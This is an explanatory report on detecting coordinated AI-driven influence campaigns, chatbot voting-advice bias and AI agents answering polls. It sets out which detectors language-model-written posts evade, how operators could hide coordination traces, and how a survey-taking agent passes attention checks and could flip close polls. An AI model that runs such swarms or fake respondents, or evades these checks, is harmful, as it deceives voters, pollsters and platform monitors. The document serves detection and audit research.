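Market-abuse law might seem better suited than competition law to dealing with learned coordination, because some market-abuse rules don't require an agreement. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or to secure an artificial price. Authorities can impose administrative penalties without proving intent, although the EU's rules on criminal penalties cover intentional abuse.

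US law depends more on state of mind. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule requires intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. In futures markets, spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can trade on it. If a program learned to spoof by itself, prosecutors would probably have to show what the people responsible for the program knew.

Even a rule based on effects fits Dou and colleagues' programs poorly, because the programs' orders don't mislead anyone. Each order is genuine, but smaller than it would be under competition. Traders generally have no duty to use everything they know, so an authority would struggle to identify which order broke the rule. US competition law also applies to financial markets, but these programs fall outside it for the same reason as Harrington's booksellers.

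Regulators have so far issued more warnings than tests for detecting coordination. A March 2025 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, listed dependence on a small number of AI providers among the risks. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology. It dealt with conflicts of interest between firms and their clients, so it wouldn't have addressed rival firms' systems learning to restrain their trading together.

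## Elections: finding accounts run as one

Someone who runs two hundred accounts during an election usually wants readers to think they belong to two hundred people. A single decision-maker controls them all, as with the Ethereum builders that bid under several names. But there is no competitive benchmark to compare posts against, so investigators have to rely mainly on what the accounts have in common.

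### Why the number of voices matters

Suppose a stranger who comes across a rumour about a candidate is 60% likely to repeat it if it is true and 40% likely if it is false. A reader with no other information who sees one stranger repeat it should put the probability that it is true at 60%. If five strangers repeat it independently, that probability rises to 88%. If one operator wrote all five posts, together they are no more evidence than a single post, but a reader who doesn't know this will be far too confident.

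Accounts run as one can create a false appearance of agreement, which Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call synthetic consensus in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Science, 2026). They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and that a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's only if its members judge independently. Readers who are deceived may also repeat the claim, adding real voices to the false ones.

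### From botnets to swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content
- adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and people's replies
- need very little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms

Older botnets mostly followed fixed scripts and repeated the same messages. Operations with human writers were more convincing, but they were expensive and slow to change tactics. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm of AI agents could run thousands of personas and stay in a community for years. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work.

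Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues concluded in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. Such swarms could exist undetected, since one that worked as intended would be hard to recognise. Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to accounts, and AI would supply volume, translation and consistent personas.

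### What investigators reported about the 2026 midterms

Reports on the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 fit that expectation. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spread two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. A recently created account posted them on X, and a network of 15 suspected bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, one of the two videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, and chatbots from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims.

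The videos were probably made with AI, but a small botnet and a few popular accounts distributed them. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks such campaigns, says Russian operations increasingly pay influencers to spread their claims. A search for large groups of similar accounts could miss an operation like this.

Other networks were larger but reached fewer real people. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports findings by two companies that track online campaigns. Alethea described a Russian state-backed operation, Doppelgänger, that used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to target US, Israeli and French elections at once. Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Associated Press' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing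 as US voters on X* (2026) reports that some of the accounts Graphika tracked posed as US voters. US intelligence agencies also found efforts by Russia, Iran and others, but these appeared minimal overall. CNA cites press reports that foreign activity did not surge around election day.

None of these reports describes a fully autonomous swarm. Experts told CNA that some operations may not have come to light yet.

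### Linking accounts through what they share

Many detection methods follow a framework that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. It relies on the fact that independent people seldom make the same unusual choices again and again. An investigator can apply it in seven steps:

1. Choose a kind of trace, such as the links that accounts post, the times at which they post, the posts they re-share or the words they use.
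2. Record which accounts left which traces.
3. Give more weight to traces that few accounts share.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest links between accounts.
6. Look for clusters, meaning groups whose members are more closely linked to each other than to everyone else.
7. Check each cluster by hand, including when the accounts were created, where their profile pictures came from and who might be running them.

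The weighting makes a large difference. A common rule sets a trace's weight to the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that share the trace. If 2,000 of 10,000 accounts post a popular news article and only four post a link to an obscure website, the article has a weight of ln(10,000/2,000), or 1.6, and the link has a weight of ln(10,000/4), or 7.8.

Suppose accounts A and B both post a popular article and an obscure link, and B also posts a video that 500 accounts shared. Account C posts the article and a different link that only four accounts shared. The usual measure of similarity between accounts, cosine similarity, runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts with identical traces. When all items count equally, A scores 0.82 with B and 0.50 with C. Giving rarer items more weight changes the scores to 0.94 and 0.04, because sharing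 a popular article is almost no evidence of who runs an account.

This similarity between accounts plays the same role as residual correlation between bidders, and it also has to be checked across too many pairs, since a million accounts form about 500 billion. Nizzoli and colleagues studied the 2019 UK election using 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users. According to Di Marco and colleagues, this study reduced the number of pairs by starting from influential users, and later work on the same data treated users as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 1%.

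A rule that flags the top 1% will flag something in every election. As with bidders, it is better to set the threshold using accounts known to be unconnected. Di Marco and colleagues also used a dataset of state-backed campaigns that a platform had identified. For each campaign, the dataset includes unconnected accounts that used the same hashtags at about the same time.

### A good detector among mostly genuine accounts

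Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 coordinated accounts and 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones. Slightly more than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly. If only 0.1% of the accounts were coordinated, it would flag 950 of them and 9,990 genuine ones.

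A second check with the same error rates would leave 9,025 coordinated accounts and 99 genuine ones in the original example, but only if the two checks' errors are unrelated. Volunteers who post the same slogan at the same hour could fail both a wording check and a timing check for the same innocent reason, so the hand check should use a different kind of evidence.

The same arithmetic applies to published counts. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 168,000 accounts that discussed six midterm campaigns and classified about 19,300 as fake or coordinated, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. If the company's method caught 95% of such accounts and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, about 7,800 of the 19,300 would be genuine. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 1,500 would be. Counts of suspicious accounts are therefore hard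 to interpret without that rate.

### Traces that language models weaken

*Anatomy of an AI-Powered Malicious Social Botnet* (2023), by Kai-Cheng Yang and Menczer, describes an early botnet that used a language model. They identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT, and named the botnet fox8 after one of the websites it promoted. They found it by searching for posts in which the model had refused a request and described itself as an AI language model, which the operator had evidently published without checking. The accounts' links to each other also exposed them, although software for recognising machine-written text couldn't distinguish them from human accounts.

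A more careful operator would filter out the refusals. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested which traces would then remain. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, and inserted fictional campaigns written by a language model, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. Each campaign had five to 20 channels, and each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. Most campaigns added four posts a day with their message.

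Antonakaki and Ioannidis generated 20 versions of the campaign three times each and tried five detectors on them. The scores in the table use the same accuracy measure as Rose and colleagues' probe scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector looks for | Easier case | Score | Harder case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Channels copy the same post | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
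| The same link within an hour | Posts carry a link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About chance |
| Posts at the same time | Within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded, with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Reworded, without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

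An operator with a language model can evade the detectors for identical text, links and timing with almost no effort. Similar meaning is harder to hide, because the accounts in a campaign have to make the same point. The detector for similar meaning could also match English posts with Russian ones.

Detection was poor when a campaign posted less. There were only ten campaign channels and up to 195 genuine ones, so even with a score of 0.94, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of the ten campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones, or about 32 channels.

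Antonakaki and Ioannidis then repeated the test in a simulation, in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 ordinary channels. Even the campaigns with four posts a day were nearly undetectable, with scores of about 0.6 for similar meaning. The main reason was that the ordinary channels had become too alike. A typical one scored about 40 times higher for similarity than its real counterpart. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than before, about 45 a day, which diluted the signal.

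Real platforms could move in this direction if people let a few popular models write their posts. The effect would probably be weaker than in the simulation, where a single model also decided what most channels posted about.

### Traces that remain

Accounts run together also tend to promote each other, even when they write very differently. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten were operators instructed to promote a candidate and a hashtag, and 40 were ordinary users, half of whom supported the operators' side. Orlando and colleagues ran each of three set-ups three times, for 50 rounds per run. In the first, the operators were told only their goal. In the second, they were also told who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

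| | Goal only | Know their teammates | Also plan together | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity in the meaning of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that telling operator agents who their teammates are produces almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. This holds for how often the operators promoted one another, but knowing their teammates accounted for less than half of the increase in the similarity of their re-shares. An investigator who looked only for planning messages would find none when the operators knew their teammates but did not plan together.

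The operators had no instructions to avoid detection. A careful campaign could hide this trace by telling its accounts to re-share one another's posts less often. Unlike rewording posts, that would cut some of the visibility the campaign wanted.

The results also show how easily unconnected people could look coordinated. Operators who knew only their goal, and not that the others were teammates, still behaved much more alike than the ordinary users did. They had the same instructions and a hashtag that nobody else knew at first. Real supporters of a candidate also share a goal and a hashtag, so the 20 ordinary users on the operators' side would be a fairer comparison than all 40.

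Simulations can also record who gave which instructions, which investigators of real campaigns rarely see. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform with 10,000 citizens and 1,000 campaign accounts under a hidden manager, which could revise its guidance during the campaign. They ran the simulation 13 times with the campaign and 13 times without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns raised trust in Russia by 0.130 and support for eating insects by 0.132. A separate campaign lowered trust in public institutions by 0.336.

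Olejnik and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate real persuasion. A language model rated how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula turned the ratings and other factors, such as a citizen's trust in the source, into changes of opinion. The simulation assumes that persuasive posts change minds, so it can't test whether they do.

Its records are more useful for testing detectors. For example, if the manager changes the message after a poor response, an investigator could check whether accounts that write differently all change their messages soon afterwards. However, the *TeleTwin* results suggest that this test would be misleading unless the simulated citizens wrote as differently from one another as real people do.

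### Telling a campaign from a movement

Genuine political movements leave many of the same traces as accounts run as one. Supporters copy a suggested message, share the same article and post during the same debate. If a campaign group asks 500 volunteers to post at noon, the posts are coordinated, but the volunteers are real people who aren't deceiving anyone about who they are. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that swarms could also learn to imitate these patterns.

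Detectors also wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. In the *TeleTwin* case where the detector flagged 16.6% of genuine channels, it flagged 27% of those aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and none of the Israeli ones. But during the Iran–Israel war, the detector for similar wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and only 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli percentages are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Channels that repeated the same sources as their neighbours were the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

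Detectors can also wrongly flag people whom a campaign has persuaded. In the *TeleTwin* simulation, some ordinary channels that saw a campaign's posts began to make the same claims in their own words. In each run of one campaign, 11 of about 65 wrongly flagged channels had done this. Checking who made a claim first might help to separate these channels from the campaign, since persuaded channels should usually take up a claim after the campaign does.

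An investigator should report false-positive rates for each political group and look for evidence of deception before accusing anyone. Such evidence includes stolen profile pictures, invented biographies, or one person controlling many accounts that pose as strangers. Automation alone is not evidence of deception. UA.News quotes a Cyabra executive who says that real users may automate their accounts without hiding who they are, and that people rather than programs run some fake profiles.

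A wrong accusation can also do political harm. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that people may call their opponents bots to discredit them. They recommend that platforms continuously monitor for unusual coordination, with public audits. They also recommend that platforms judge whether accounts are authentic and independent rather than whether their posts are true.

### Who holds the data

Outside researchers have lost much of the data these methods need. Twitter, now called X, ended free research access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU, but this is of limited help with elections elsewhere.

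A small sample of posts is a poor substitute for the full set. Suppose two accounts post the same rare link 20 times each, always within a minute of each other. A random 10% sample of all posts has only a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of including both posts from any given pair. On average, the sample will contain 0.2 of the 20 pairs, so the accounts will usually look unconnected.

Even full access to public posts may not show how a post spread. Di Marco and colleagues explain that Twitter's interface credited every retweet to the original author, even when a user had found the post through someone else's retweet. Researchers therefore have to guess the path from who follows whom.

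Platforms can also see login addresses and devices, which may reveal a common operator even when the posts seem to come from different people. But outsiders can seldom check the platforms' conclusions. In October 2026, X announced that it had suspended more than 13,000 accounts linked to China, Russia and Iran. It published no detailed evidence and did not say how many were linked to each country, as Yang reports in *X Suspends 13,000 Accounts Linked To China, Russia And Iran*.

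Companies that provide language models have another source of evidence, the prompts themselves. Myers (2026) reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that an OpenAI team reviewed ChatGPT prompts that software had flagged for attempts to create false election content. The company can see a prompt that asks for a hundred versions of the same message, even if the resulting posts are worded differently. An operator can avoid this monitoring by running an open model on its own computers.

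### Whether such campaigns change votes

Finding a network of fake accounts doesn't show that anyone listened to it. Cyabra's figures suggest few people did, since real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X. Linvill told the Associated Press the China-linked network had "no chance" of tipping any real political conversation. US intelligence agencies found no evidence that a foreign adversary had successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to sources cited in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026).

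But some campaigns do reach people. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence on how posts spread in the 2019 UK election. But they also simulated how far posts would travel from the accounts behind 19 state-backed campaigns. In several cases, the posts travelled at least as far as they would have from an equal number of the best-connected accounts. The simulations did not measure whether the posts would change anyone's mind.

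Small effects on votes would be very hard to detect, even though a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, a researcher would need to compare about 157,000 people who had seen the campaign with the same number who hadn't, and the two groups would have to be otherwise alike. A study that finds no effect may therefore have been too small to find one that mattered. The result of a single race can't show whether a campaign changed votes either. The candidate in the Storm-1516 videos won his election, but nobody knows how many votes he would have received without them.

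Influence networks also have aims other than changing votes. Linvill says the China-linked network has been more effective at suppressing information, because its accounts frequently harass members of the Chinese diaspora. Neither election results nor a search for similar accounts will reveal the people who stop posting because of this harassment.

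## Elections: chatbots that lean alike and polls answered by AI

Chatbots can push voters in the same direction without anyone arranging it, unlike a network of fake accounts, which someone has to run. This can happen because many people ask the same few products about parties and candidates, and those products share some of their mistakes.

### Why competing chatbots may not cancel out

Suppose that five equally popular chatbots each tilt their users' votes towards one of two parties. The tilts vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. If they are independent, a tilt to the left in one chatbot will often offset a tilt to the right in another. If any two of them correlate at r, the average tilt has a standard deviation of

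2 × √((1 + 4r) ÷ 5)

The last column assumes that the tilts follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between chatbots | Standard deviation of the average tilt | Chance that the average exceeds 2 points either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 28% |
| 1 (identical) | 2.0 | 32% |

At a correlation of 0.8 between their tilts, five chatbots protect an election little better than one. But these tilts are only among users, so if a tenth of voters use a chatbot, a 2-point tilt moves the overall result by 0.2 points.

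### The Dutch test

The Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the general election of 29 October 2025. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that it gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked them for voting advice. The authority compared their advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids that match a voter's answers to party positions.

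The authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Voters had elected 15 parties to parliament in 2023, so with equal numbers of profiles per party, an adviser that always found the matching party would have named these two about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never put four other parties first, including the Christian Democrats, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

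*Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) reports that the right-wing PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Centrist and small parties lost out. Because the errors towards the right and left nearly balance, an auditor who measured only a left–right tilt would have missed most of the bias.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggests that chatbots pick a party that looks like a safe choice for the voter's side of politics and can't always tell similar parties apart. The two parties the chatbots favoured were also forecast to win the most seats, so the models may have had more text about them. But the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a young party with less media coverage, so coverage can't be the whole explanation.

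The press release pools the results for the four chatbots, which makes it hard to judge how alike they were. If one chatbot named the two parties in 80% of cases, the other three averaged about 48%. Both figures are far above 13%, but the gap between them suggests that the chatbots differed a good deal in how strongly they leaned.

### How a benchmark or a question can create a tilt

Auditors need a reference answer, and their choice of reference can change the result. The Dutch profiles gave every party equal weight, so the 56% figure should be compared with the two parties' share of the profiles rather than their share of the vote. The two parties won about 39% of the vote in the 2023 election, and using that as the reference would make 56% look less dramatic.

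*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026), a German audit, used a different reference and found that following Gemini's advice would bring most respondents closer to a party that shares their policy views. But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard proximity model did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. Both findings can hold because advice can match voters to parties better than their own choices do and still favour one party when it is wrong.

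A proximity model picks the party whose positions are closest to the voter's, and Atkinson and Saproza's version gives more weight to issues the voter cares about. Suppose a voter agrees with party A on six issues and with party B on four others that matter more to her. If the four count double, B wins by 8 to 6. If they count 1.4 times as much, A wins by 6 to 5.6. A chatbot that recommends B to such voters will look accurate under the first weighting and biased under the second. A ratio like 1.5 is therefore more convincing if it holds under several reasonable weightings.

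Question wording also affects which way a chatbot appears to lean. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot whether it agrees with 30 political statements, and agreeing is the left-wing answer to 20 of them. A chatbot that agrees with everything will look left-wing, but it will look right-wing if the auditor reverses every statement.

NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested how wording affects voice assistants' factual errors by presenting 20 false claims in three ways, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. ChatGPT and Gemini each repeated 5% of the claims after a neutral question. After a leading question, ChatGPT repeated 10% and Gemini 20%. When the researchers asked for a radio script containing the falsehood, ChatGPT repeated 50% and Gemini 45%. Either product could therefore look worse, depending on the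 mix of prompts.

### One false claim in three tools

One of the fake Storm-1516 videos, posted on 20 October 2026, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, NewsGuard found almost 24 hours later that Google's Gemini and AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it.

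The claim was too new to be in the models' training data, so the tools almost certainly found it on the web. News organisations had not yet published a rebuttal, which left what researchers call a data void. Under the definitions used here, the tools were responding to the same false public information, not coordinating. A voter who checked Gemini's answer against Copilot's would still have taken the second as confirmation.

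It is unclear whether the Russian operation behind the video was targeting chatbots. An investigator could test the explanation by repeating the question with web search turned off, then giving each tool the same pages with and without the claim.

Chatbots do better with older falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which journalists and NewsGuard asked several products questions based on 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots debunked about three quarters of them on average and did better than traditional search engines, while AI summaries did worse. NewsGuard had already fact-checked these narratives, some of which were months old. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how chatbots will handle a new rumour on its first day, and auditors should repeat their questions as a story develops.

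### Auditing several chatbots at once

An audit of voting advice that can detect a shared tilt could go like this:

1. Write a fixed set of voter profiles, with the same number for each party, before seeing any answers.
2. Obtain a reference answer for each profile from at least two voting aids, and report separately the profiles on which they disagree.
3. Give every profile to every chatbot several times, each time in a new conversation and within the same few days. Record the model version and whether it searched the web.
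4. Repeat this with different wordings, with the parties in a different order, and in each language that many voters use.
5. For each chatbot and party, subtract the share of profiles for which the reference names that party from the share for which the chatbot does. The difference is the chatbot's tilt.
6. Correlate the tilts of each pair of chatbots across parties. Then take the profiles that both got wrong, and count how often they named the same wrong party.

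The repeated runs separate a stable tilt from random variation. Comparing tilts party by party matters because one left–right score for each of five chatbots would be far too little data to estimate a correlation.

The second reference protects against a false link between the chatbots. If a voting aid misjudges a profile, every chatbot that judges it correctly will appear to make the same mistake.

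Even unrelated errors will often match if the chatbots favour the same parties. Suppose two chatbots each name the PVV in 60% of their errors and GroenLinks-PvdA in the other 40%. When both are wrong about the same voter, they will name the same party 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Agreement well above that would suggest that they misread the same voters in the same way. But for the election, the shared preference for two parties matters more than whether the errors fall on the same voters.

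### Polls answered by AI

AI systems can also answer opinion polls in place of voters. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent on OpenAI's o4-mini to show how. The agent receives a random persona, including an age, education level and home state, and remembers its earlier answers. It simulates reading time and mouse movements, and types with occasional mistakes.

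Westwood tested the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch bots and careless people. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN.

A short instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of agents choosing the party's 2028 presidential candidate from 38.3% to 97.3%. Westwood calculated how many such agents it would have taken to change the results of seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 would have put the other candidate ahead, and 55 to 97 would have moved the new lead outside the margin of error. The numbers are small because the race was close. A 1-point lead among 1,599 respondents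 is about 16 people, so 17 false respondents who all back the trailing candidate are enough to reverse it.

Averaging polls only partly corrects for false respondents. Adding 30 of them to a sample of 1,500 moves the gap between two candidates by about 2 points. If this happens in five of ten polls, the average gap moves by about 1 point, and no single poll looks unusual.

However, Westwood did not get any agents into a real polling panel. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a panel that tracks its members' devices and past behaviour. One of them works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it. Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts and would need the panel to select them, and that polls that recruit people by postal address are probably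 immune.

### How many respondents are AI

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well: one examined typing patterns, one checked for superhuman knowledge, two used different kinds of hidden instruction that only a machine would read, and one was an automated check for bots. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people.

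On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Correcting for false alarms, based on the in-person group, lowers these rates to about 4% and 40%, and the Prolific figure isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates may still be too high, since people who look up or paste answers can fail too.

A study funded by Prolific found less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake and hasn't let outsiders examine its detector. The two studies report different levels of AI use but the same worst platform, so a pollster's choice of supplier matters.

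Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests. It evaded all the tests it attempted, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid $1. They conclude that such agents are too slow and expensive to earn money from surveys. However, an operator trying to change a poll wouldn't need to make a profit, and 52 responses would cost about $324 at that price. Getting the accounts onto a panel and learning its tests in advance would be harder, so pollsters have a good reason to keep changing their tests.

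### Finding respondents that one system produced

Westwood's agents gave answers that were plausible one at a time but too regular as a group. None of the personas under 30 owned a home, for example, although many real Americans of that age do. As with bidders whose own records look competitive, a pollster has to compare respondents with each other:

1. Predict each answer from the respondent's age, education, region and party, using a sample that is hard for AI agents to enter, such as one recruited by post.
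2. Find the answers that the prediction doesn't explain, and look for groups of respondents who share unusual combinations of them.
3. Check whether those respondents also share devices, joining dates, typing rhythms or completion times.
4. Set the threshold with verified people, because 1,599 respondents form almost 1.3 million pairs.

Comparing the wording of open answers would probably help less, since the answers from Westwood's agents were very different from one another.

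Pollsters may also be able to detect biased agents whose answers don't fit their stated party. Westwood's agents kept their assigned party when told to favour the Republicans, so nearly all of the roughly 30% who called themselves Democrats backed the Republican candidate. If 25 of the 500 Democrats in a real poll backed the Republican, adding 52 agents would raise that number to about 41, which a pollster might well notice. An operator could avoid this by making every agent claim to be a Republican, but many pollsters adjust their samples to match known party shares, which would cancel much of the effect. Agents that claim to be independents would be harder to catch.

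A suspicious group may be the work of people rather than an AI system. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people abroad who fill in surveys for money, exchange tips and trade account details. Real respondents may also paste in answers from a chatbot. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. If many respondents used the same model, their answers would be correlated even though each person acted alone. Matching opinions are therefore weak evidence of a single operator unless the accounts also share technical traces.

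### From advice to votes

None of these studies measured votes. The Dutch authority tested invented profiles, Atkinson and Saproza worked out what would happen if people followed the advice, and Westwood's poll results are calculations. In the Dutch election, the centrist party D66 won the most votes even though the chatbots seldom put it first, so chatbot advice should not be taken as evidence of how people vote.

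The effect depends on how many voters ask a chatbot, how many of them change their vote because of the answer, and how far the advice leans. An audit can measure only the lean. If 10% of voters ask, a fifth of those follow the advice, and the advice favours one party by 10 points more than their own choices would, that party gains 0.2 points overall.

Researchers could measure a chatbot's effect on votes more easily than the effect of fake accounts, because they can randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot or an ordinary voting aid and later ask how they voted. If the chatbot shifted its users' votes by 5 percentage points, a study with about 1,600 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.
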